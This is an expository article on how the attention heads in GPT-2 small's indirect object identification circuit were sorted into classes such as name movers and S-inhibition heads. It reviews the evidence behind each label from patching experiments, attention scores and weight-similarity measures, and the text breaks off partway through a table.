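# Functional classes of attention heads in hand-found transformer circuits

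## Attention heads, circuits and the indirect object task

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's language models. An attention head is a unit in a transformer that reads information at some positions in a text and writes it to others. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's output by working out what its parts compute. Those who do this by hand usually present the result as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. They then sort the circuit's attention heads into classes and name each class for its role, such as name mover, induction head or negative head.

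The most widely used classes come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes one kind of sentence, known as the indirect object task. The paper described a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Researchers still try out new methods on GPT-2 small, although it is tiny by the standards of 2026. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls the task the most replicated in its literature and checks its algorithms against the 2022 classes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also uses the 26 heads as its hand-made reference.

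### What a head reads and writes

GPT-2 small breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

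The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text, and every head and every MLP adds its output to it. If x is the stream before a layer, h_j the output of the layer's j-th head and m the output of its MLP, the layer turns x into x + Σ_j h_j + m. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a head in an early layer can write information to it that a head in a later layer reads. Each head works in far fewer dimensions than the stream has, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other.

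A head has two halves. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head attends. The head forms a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector at each position up to that point, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head writes when it attends somewhere. The head's output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where A_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j and W_OV is the matrix of the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the halves can be studied separately, since where the head attends does not affect what it would write from a given position. Role names rely on this separation. "Name mover", for example, combines a claim about the QK circuit, that the head attends to names, with a claim about the OV circuit, that it copies what it finds.

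A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which earlier heads have already written to, so an earlier head can affect the later head through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from the positions it attends to.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position (layer norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, or raw score, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since the stream is a sum, each head's output h contributes separately to each logit. This contribution, called the head's direct effect, is roughly the dot product of h with the token's column of W_U. A head can also affect the logits indirectly by changing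 what later heads do, and its direct and indirect effects can differ a great deal.

### The task

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Four positions have standard labels. IO is the indirect object, Mary. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, John. END is the last token of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filled with a hundred common English first names and short lists of places and objects, with the two names in the opening clause in both orders. They chose the task because it involves real English grammar and a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

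The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names.

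Two later checks found accuracy below 99.3%. For the 2024 post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, one researcher ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly nine million prompts that fit the templates with the subject named first. The model scored the subject above the indirect object in 1.348% of them, and the failures clustered on certain names. For example, when Lisa gives something to Katie, the mean logit difference is close to zero. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7%. The most likely reason is a stricter measure. The 2022 figure counts a prompt as correct if Mary scores higher than John, even if some third token ranks above both.

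### Removing and swapping parts

Researchers test whether a head matters for the task by changing its output and measuring how the logit difference changes. Ablation, or knockout, replaces the output with an uninformative value, which can be chosen in several ways.

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets h to 0. It is crude because later components may rely on the head's usual output as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation sets h to its average over a reference set of prompts. This erases information that varies across the set, such as which name the head is writing, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that it is writing a name. Resample ablation sets h to h(x′), its value on some other prompt x′. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats mean and resample ablation as more principled than zero ablation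 because both keep the model closer to its normal range of activity. The two are not interchangeable, though. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many real ones in turn and averages their effects.

The reference set matters as much as the method. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so a head's average over IOI prompts would still show that some name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three different names, like "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They also took each average within a single template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the replacement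 value, the metric and the reference distribution as decisions that authors often leave implicit.

Activation patching, which swaps in activity from a chosen prompt, can answer finer questions than simply removing a component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a patch only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt replaces the repeated "John" with "Alice", the patch reveals components that depend on a name being repeated. If it keeps the grammar but changes all the names, the patch reveals components that carry the names themselves. Neither patch reveals a head that responds to neither change, however much that head contributes to processing the sentence.

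An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Suppose that patching head A lowers the score for Mary. A might write to the output itself, or it might steer a later head B that does, and the patch cannot tell these apart. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. For a sender h and a set of receivers R, it measures the effect of the path h → R alone, in four runs of the model:

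1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the three-name version and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt again with h set to its value from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its value from the first run. Record what now arrives at R.
4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more, give R the recorded input, let everything after R respond normally, and read off the change in logit difference.

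Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from h to R that passes through another head, but leaves routes through the MLPs, which are not frozen. The procedure measures the direct effect of h on the logits when R is the final residual stream, and how much h affects a later head's attention when R is that head's queries. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any collection of paths, so researchers can state a whole explanation as a set of important paths and test it at once.

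### The circuit on one sentence

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first found the heads that write to the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit is easier to follow forwards, from input to output.

In the Mary and John sentence, previous-token heads act at "went", the word just after the first John, and write to the residual stream there that the preceding token was John. At the second John, two groups of heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first John, while induction heads attend to "went", which they find using the information the previous-token heads wrote there. Both groups write to the residual stream at the second John, marking John as repeated and indicating where the first John stood.

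At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second John and copy information from it to that position. This information enters the queries of the name movers, heads that attend to names and copy them to the output. It makes the name movers attend mostly to Mary, instead of splitting their attention between Mary and John, which raises Mary's logit. Negative name movers at the same position lower her logit, but by less. Backup name movers contribute little unless the regular ones are knocked out.

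| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Position | Claimed job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to the earlier copy of the current token and signal that it is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Signal the same repeat by attending to the token after the earlier copy |
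| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Steer the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over the copying when name movers are missing |

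The layer numbers rise roughly in the order in which the classes act, because a head can only use what earlier layers have written. The classes match the three-step procedure less closely. No separate class finds the names, because the name movers already tend to attend to them. "Discarding" John means that the name movers attend less to his name, which stays in the residual stream throughout.

The table simplifies the evidence in other ways too. Wang and colleagues labelled heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention is less sharply focused than that of other heads in their classes. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR 2023 site gives 28 heads in seven classes, but the paper itself lists 26. The circuit contains only attention heads. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated, but all the MLPs stay active in that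 test. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave John the higher logit on average. They left the question of what the MLPs contribute to future work.

### Why researchers group heads

The most obvious reason to group heads into roles is the size of the circuits. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) treats GPT-2's heads and MLPs as a graph and counts 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The IOI circuit is a small part of the model, but it is still large. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) counts 1,041 edges in it when each head is split into query, key and value and the MLPs are included. Nobody can reason about a thousand edges at once. Seven roles and the connections between them fit on one page, and a reader can use them to predict what should happen when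 a name moves or a head is removed. Elhage and colleagues had the same difficulty with one-layer models. They could write down what every weight did, but there was still "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

Grouping also suits this circuit in particular because Wang and colleagues found several heads for each job, so a head-by-head description would repeat the same statement three or four times. Class names also give researchers a shared vocabulary. The automated search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* returned a circuit of only nine heads, all among the 26. Because the classes already had names, the researchers could immediately report that this circuit included previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, and so covered the route from the first John to the output.

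To get the detailed graph's 1,041 edges, the researchers took the diagram of classes and, wherever an arrow runs from one class to another, connected every member of the first class to every member of the second. They therefore assumed that heads in the same class have the same connections.

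## How a head is given a role name

Wang and colleagues named their classes as they traced the circuit backwards from the output, so the evidence behind each name depends on the step at which they found the heads. At each step, they generally picked a receiver, such as the final logits or the queries of heads they had already named, and ran path patching to it from every earlier head, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They kept the heads whose effects on the logit difference stood out, looked at where these heads attended, and guessed what the heads did. They named the heads after that guess and, in most cases, tested it.

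### The search, step by step

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers. They called the other two, which also attend to names, negative name movers.

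Wang and colleagues next investigated what the name movers depend on. They set aside the name movers' values because these heads seemed to just copy their input, and the keys because they reasoned that Mary appears too early in the sentence for that position to hold much information about the task. That left the queries at the final "to". Four heads had a clear effect through these queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first John and less to Mary, so the researchers named the four S-inhibition heads.

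They then looked for heads that influence the S-inhibition heads and found four that act through the S-inhibition heads' values at the second John. They sorted these into two pairs by attention pattern. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second John to the first, so they were named duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second John to the token after the first, as induction heads do. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the score of B as the next token. The same search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added 0.10 to the duplicate-token class and 5.8 and 5.9 to the induction class. A further search for heads that influence the induction heads' keys found 2.2 and 4.11, which mostly attend to the preceding token.

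The last class came from a check for missed name movers. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the first search with those heads still knocked out, and named the heads that now had the largest direct effects "backup name movers".

### The tests

The test for name movers is the copy score. Take N = 1,000 occurrences of names, and let x_k be the residual stream at the k-th name, n_k, after the first MLP. The score is

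copy score = (1/N) Σ_k 1[n_k is among the top five tokens of W_U LN(W_OV x_k)],

where LN is the final layer norm and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The calculation simulates a head that attends entirely to the name. All three name movers score above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced W_OV with −W_OV, and the score was 98%, against 12% for an average head.

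The copy score measures only the OV circuit, so a head could score highly without ever attending to a name in a real sentence. A second test therefore measures how the head's attention relates to its output. Over 500 prompts, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

The tests for the early heads measure attention on text without meaning. Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tokens and repeated the whole sequence, giving 200 positions. With A_ij again standing for the attention from position i to position j, the three scores are

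- previous-token score = the mean of A_{i,i−1} over all positions after the first,
- duplicate score = the mean of A_{i,i−100} over the second half,
- induction score = the mean of A_{i,i−99} over the second half.

If position 5 holds "lamp" and position 6 holds "seven", then position 105 holds "lamp" again. A duplicate-token head at position 105 should attend to position 5, and an induction head should attend to position 6. Because the sequence has no grammar and no story about two people, a high score is evidence that the head behaves this way outside the task.

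Most of the early heads passed the tests for their roles. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for the duplicate score, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction score. An induction head should also raise the model's output score for the token it attends to. Both 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the correct next token on these sequences.

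### What each name rests on

| Class | Path that singled out the heads | What the name describes | Follow-up test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name movers | To the logits | What they write | Copy score |
| Negative name movers | To the logits | What they write | Copy score with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition heads | To the name movers' queries | Their effect on later heads | Swapping in their output from altered IOI prompts |
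| Duplicate-token heads | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Where they attend | Duplicate score |
| Induction heads | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | Where they attend | Induction score and copying |
| Previous-token heads | To the induction heads' keys | Where they attend | Previous-token score |
| Backup name movers | To the logits, with the name movers knocked out | What they do after a knockout | Attention compared with output |

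The names therefore describe different things. "Name mover" mainly describes a head's output. "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads, so if the name movers stopped responding to head 8.6, the label would no longer fit it, even if nothing inside 8.6 had changed. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. "Duplicate-token" and "previous-token" describe where a head attends but do not specify what it writes. "Backup" describes how a head behaves after researchers have damaged the model.

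A head can meet several of these criteria at once, and its name then depends on which test came first. After the name movers were knocked out, some S-inhibition heads also raised the logit difference directly, but they kept their old label because the backup class took only unlabeled heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found more such cases in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, where they recomputed the attention scores for GPT-2 small on 128 random sequences. Name movers 9.9 and 9.6 have the seventh and eighth highest induction scores in the model (0.458 and 0.437), while backup head 10.1 ranks sixth and negative head 10.7 ranks tenth. A researcher who began with repeated random tokens might well have classed all four as induction heads.

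The procedure can also leave out heads that fit a class description. Head 5.1 has the highest induction score in the recomputed list (0.936) and 0.5 has the highest duplicate score (0.703), but neither is among the 26 heads. That need not be a mistake, since Wang and colleagues were looking for heads that matter for the task, but the circuit's "induction heads" are only some of the model's induction heads. The same is true of copying heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of every head and found 21 further name-copying heads, six of which the 2022 study had identified.

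Redundancy causes more serious omissions, because a head can look unimportant when another head does the same work. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the logit differences F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) should stay close. They did when K was a random set or a whole class. But a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to widen the gap reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The sets it found usually mixed classes; one contained heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7. Components outside the circuit's 26 heads evidently matter a lot when certain combinations are missing, and removing one class at a time did not reveal this.

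### Judgement calls

Effect sizes vary gradually, so researchers have to decide where a class ends. Wang and colleagues describe most of their cut-offs only in words, such as a "significant" effect. For the backup heads they give a number, having "arbitrarily" kept the eight heads that had no other label and whose effect exceeded 2%. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. They say the exact choice hardly changes the circuit's behaviour, which is plausible given how little some of these heads contribute. In one of their tests, removing head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The 2022 text lists 9.0 as a backup head, but the list that Yamagiwa and colleagues took from the paper's 2023 conference version has 11.3 instead.

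Labelling the "fuzzy" heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, was another judgement call. Head 5.8 places less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after the first John, but it counts as an induction head because only the token at the start of the text gets more. Head 5.9 attends to the token after the first John and also to tokens before John. Head 0.10 attends to the first John but spreads its attention over the words between the first John and the second. It does not stand out on the duplicate score. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, though it attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name. Its label may therefore fit the task but not random tokens.

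Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the QK circuits of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens, or whether their OV circuits copy positional information. They also did not fully analyze the induction heads' weights or investigate how those heads produce the position signal that the S-inhibition heads use. For both classes, the evidence about attention is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how the heads produce their output.

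Later researchers tend to drop these qualifications when they reuse the classes. A table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 all as attending to the token after the first mention of the subject. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks the model's weights into simpler parts, objects that the 2022 work gave a blueprint of the heads without explaining their underlying computations. It then analyses previous-token head 4.11 in detail and says that 2.2 can be interpreted in the same way. But on the recomputed scores, 4.11 places 0.988 of its attention on the previous token and 2.2 only 0.485, which ranks 2.2 fourth in the model rather than second.

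### Looking for the classes in the weights

If the classes reflect how the model is built, measurements that do not use the labels should show some trace of them. Heads that work together should have weights that fit together, and heads of the same class might have similar weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-2 small.

They wanted an alternative to the Composition Score, a measure from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. For an earlier head with matrix W and a later head with matrix W′, that score is ‖W′W‖_F / (‖W′‖_F ‖W‖_F), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A few directions with large weights can dominate it. The Projection Kernel ignores the size of the weights and compares only directions. Each head has query, key, value and output weights, and each of these spans a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual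 stream. Between two such subspaces S and S′ there are 64 principal angles, found by taking the closest pair of directions, then the closest pair at right angles to those already taken, and so on. The measure is

PK(S, S′) = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

which runs from 0, when the subspaces share nothing, to 64, when they coincide. Two random subspaces score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3. A high score between one head's output subspace and a later head's query subspace means that the later head can read much of what the earlier one writes.

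Yamagiwa and colleagues changed the original labels slightly for this comparison. They replaced 0.10 with 0.5 and dropped 5.8 and 5.9, removing all three fuzzy heads. They also extended the previous-token and induction classes with unlabelled heads that ranked in the top ten on the attention scores. This gave 36 labelled heads, including ten previous-token heads and six induction heads. Each head has one label, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

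They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by how well the earlier head's output matched the later head's queries, keys or values, and took the top 20 pairs of each type. Of these 60 links, 18 joined two labelled heads under the Projection Kernel and three under the Composition Score. Chance would give about four, since a quarter of the heads have labels. They also scored how early the labelled heads appear in the full ranking, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 here for a random one. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265.

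Some of the strongest links match the 2022 circuit. S-inhibition head 8.10 connects to the queries of name mover 9.6 and backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, and previous-token head 4.11 connects to the keys of induction heads. But the top 20 links don't include the middle of the circuit, where the duplicate-token and induction heads should feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that a version of the Composition Score that splits the weights into separate directions works better and can rediscover the IOI circuit from the weights alone. This supports the connections between heads more than their role names, since two heads can be strongly connected whatever their roles are.

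In the other test, which examines the classes directly, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by the overlap between weights of the same type and checked whether pairs from one class ranked highest. The figures below give the probability that a pair from the class outranks a pair outside it, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Class (number of heads) | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs | Mean |
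| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token (3) | 0.453 | 0.360 | 0.418 | 0.562 | 0.448 |
| Previous-token (10) | 0.748 | 0.732 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 0.817 |
| Induction (6) | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.879 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| Name movers (3) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.821 | 0.712 | 0.881 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
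| Backup name movers (8) | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.733 |

Across all classes the mean is 0.809, compared with 0.785 for the Composition Score. Most classes are therefore at least partly visible in the weights, but two results don't fit the labels. The duplicate-token heads overlap no more than arbitrary pairs of heads do, although they all attend to earlier copies of a token. The backup heads have similar queries and keys, but their output subspaces overlap less than those of most pairs.

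The high figures also need some caution. Pairs from the same class are so rare that, even with a good score, other pairs far outnumber them near the top of the ranking. The mean area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.047. Induction heads reach 0.685 on their keys, but four of the six are not in the IOI circuit and got their label from the induction score. Their result shows that heads with similar attention patterns have similar keys, but it does not establish that the circuit's classes are real. Depth could also explain part of the effect, because heads of one class are often in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads within a layer usually overlap more than average whatever their class. The test compares each class with all other pairs in the model, so it cannot separate role from depth.

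The similarity score also depends on the measure used. Procrustes similarity, which rotates one weight matrix to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them, scores the name movers' outputs at 1.000, while the Projection Kernel scores them at 0.712. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated their tests on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with IOI labels from other researchers. The Projection Kernel again found labelled heads better than the Composition Score, averaging 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2.

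A weight measure can pick out a head without showing what it does. In GPT-2 small, the Projection Kernel singled out head 4.7, whose output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. The head belongs to none of the seven classes. Yamagiwa and colleagues had to examine its attention pattern to learn what it does, and found that it tends to attend to its own position.

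## Name movers and the S-inhibition heads that steer them

A head's weights can suggest which other heads it interacts with, but researchers need experiments on real prompts to find out what information passes between them. They have studied this most thoroughly near the end of the circuit, where the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act on the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0).

### The evidence for name movers

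The name movers are the best-supported class because Wang and colleagues tested each part of the heads' proposed role separately. Path patching showed that they directly affect the output, and the copy score tested whether they copy names. On real prompts, a head's attention to a name also correlated with how strongly it wrote that name to the output.

Name movers are also easier to test than earlier heads because their output translates directly into token scores, which a person can read. An S-inhibition head matters mainly through its effect on the queries of later heads, and queries can't be turned into words in a similar way. Even for name movers, the translation is only approximate. Wang and colleagues left out the final layer norm when they measured how strongly a head writes toward a name, so their values are not on the scale of real logits, although the corrections they tried gave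 similar correlations.

Later work supports the claim that name movers attend to the indirect object and copy it. *Talking Heads* reports a stricter copying test, counting only the top-ranked token, on which head 9.9 scored 100% and the S-inhibition heads scored 0%. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) isolated the part of the residual stream that 9.9 responds to when it attends to the indirect object. The strength of this part cleanly separated names from other words. They also found that the model adds the relevant information to the indirect object's position very early. Wang and colleagues had not examined this because they set aside the name movers' keys.

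None of this evidence shows that the heads copy only names. The copy score used only names as input, so a head that copies any kind of word would also score high.

### Two signals that normally agree

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second John. But the name movers have to avoid the first John, which the S-inhibition heads don't attend to directly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the S-inhibition heads read information that earlier heads have written at the second John and pass it on in two forms. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name and makes the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the location of the first John and makes them avoid that location, whatever name is there.

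In an ordinary prompt, both signals steer attention away from the same word, so their effects can't be told apart. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the prompts in three ways. They replaced the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition, swapped the two names in the opening clause, or made Mary the giver instead of John. Combinations of these changes, together with the original prompts, gave six datasets. For each dataset, they saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, inserted all four into a run on the original prompt, and recomputed everything downstream.

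They then fitted a formula to the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok.

S_pos is 1 when the position signal matches the original and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The table shows the formula's predictions and the measured values. The example prompts supply only the S-inhibition heads' output; the model's own input is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

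| Position signal | Token signal | Opening of the prompt that supplies the heads' output | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John | 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Original | Random | When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom | 2.31 + 0 = 2.31 | 2.45 |
| Original | Inverted | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary | 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 | 1.77 |
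| Inverted | Original | When John and Mary went to the store, John | −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Random | When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom | −2.31 + 0 = −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | Inverted | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary | −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30 | −3.16 |

In both rows where the signals conflict, the model's preference follows the position signal. When the heads' output comes from "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the token signal still marks John as the name to avoid, but the position signal now marks the first name, which is Mary in the sentence the model is reading. The logit difference falls to −0.99, so the model prefers John. When the position is right and the name is wrong, the logit difference is 1.77 and the model still prefers Mary.

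The two effects are nearly additive, as in the formula. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the token signal, compared with a predicted 4.62. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.78 when the position signal is right and by 2.17 when it is wrong, compared with a predicted 1.98.

Wang and colleagues give the formula's mean error as 7% of the baseline. The rounded values in the table give 0.28, or about 8%. All six measured values are higher than the predictions, which suggests that the formula lacks a constant term. Adding 0.28 to every prediction would cut the mean error to 0.10. The constant could reflect a slight preference for Mary from a source other than these two signals. The formula describes six averages with two fitted numbers, so the close fit is weak evidence that it would predict individual prompts well.

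The researchers did not restrict the swap to the path through the name movers' queries, so the logit differences also include every later effect of the S-inhibition heads. They avoided path patching because it would have left out the interactions between the backup and negative heads. They checked the name movers' attention separately and found that the two signals account for the whole average difference between attention to Mary and attention to the first John. With both signals inverted, the name movers attend to the first John and copy his name.

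The S-inhibition heads output two signals, a name and a location, and a researcher can change either one without the other. Neither signal marks a word as the grammatical subject. When a researcher inverts both, the heads draw the name movers' attention away from the indirect object, so the name "S-inhibition" fits only ordinary prompts, where the repeated name is the subject.

### What the position signal contains

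The S-inhibition heads could signal a name's location as the tenth token, the token eight places back, or the second name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues ruled out an absolute position. They replaced the heads' output with output from prompts with a longer opening, which moved both mentions of John by the same amount, and the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They expected the signal to encode mostly the distance between the two mentions, but had no complete answer. The result is equally consistent with order, because a longer opening does not change which name comes first.

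*Talking Heads* (from 2024) points toward order. The researchers split each head's OV matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple terms:

W = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Each term reads the residual stream along one direction, v_i, and writes along one direction, u_i, with strength s_i. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms. The researchers number them from zero, so 8.10.1 is the second term in head 8.10. They compared every term in the four S-inhibition heads with the QK circuit of name mover 9.9, and in each head one term matched far better than the rest. Term 8.6.2, for example, scored five standard deviations above the average for its head.

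To test whether these terms matter, they deleted the terms one at a time and measured 9.9's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Each deletion usually lowered this inhibition score by 7–14%, although deleting the term from 7.3 had little effect. They also tested keeping only the best-matching term in each of the four heads. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four of the 256 terms preserved nearly half of it. When they instead kept the term with the largest s_i in each head, the score was only 0.04, so the directions these heads write along most strongly are not the ones that steer the name mover.

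The researchers then replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one of these fixed directions. They used 200 prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. Scaling 8.10.1 one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The inserted vector came entirely from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, so this direction must carry a position signal. Random heads and other terms did not have this effect.

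Interventions like this can mislead, because a vector may change the output by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. This problem is known as the subspace illusion. The researchers therefore swapped the activity along these directions between closely matched prompts, which removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A baseline from the work that described the illusion gave −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for the purpose gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions found in the weights come fairly close to the optimised one. When Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in the heads' complete output, the logit difference fell by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99. The prompts and methods differ, but the gap suggests that these few directions carry most, but not all, of the position signal.

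A signal for "first or second" needs only one dimension when a sentence has two names, but longer lists need more. When *Talking Heads* tested lists of objects, scaling a single inhibition term could no longer direct head 9.9 to every item and mostly sent its attention to the first or last. Varying three of the terms together produced a separate region for each item, until the regions began to break up at around nine or ten items. The terms seem to encode order, but they could instead encode distance, since later items in a list are also closer to the end of the prompt.

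The token signal is harder to characterize. It has to distinguish many names, which a single direction could hardly do. It also doesn't seem to encode a name in the form used for output, since the S-inhibition heads scored 0% on the copying test.

### How the four heads divide the signals

Wang and colleagues always swapped the output of all four heads together, so their formula gives no information about any one head. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested the heads separately. They first repeated the original experiment on their own GPT-2 small prompts, leaving out the random names, and obtained

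logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok.

Both effects are a little smaller than in 2022, and position again matters more, by a factor of 2.6 instead of 2.3. This confirms the original result fairly directly, on a new dataset with 10,000 examples in each split.

They then replaced the outputs of every subset of one, two or three heads with their outputs on altered prompts. For each subset, they measured how closely the resulting logit difference matched the formula's prediction for a change in only one signal. If the altered prompt inverts both signals, replacing the outputs of heads that carry only the position signal should shift the logit difference by the position effect only. The table gives the mean squared errors for the single heads and for the two sets that best fit the position prediction.

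| Heads swapped | Error for position | Error for token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.3 | 12.03 | 4.07 |
| 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.80 |
| 8.6 | 5.81 | 4.21 |
| 8.10 | 7.28 | 2.82 |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 2.45 | 6.83 |
| 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 | 2.52 | 8.08 |

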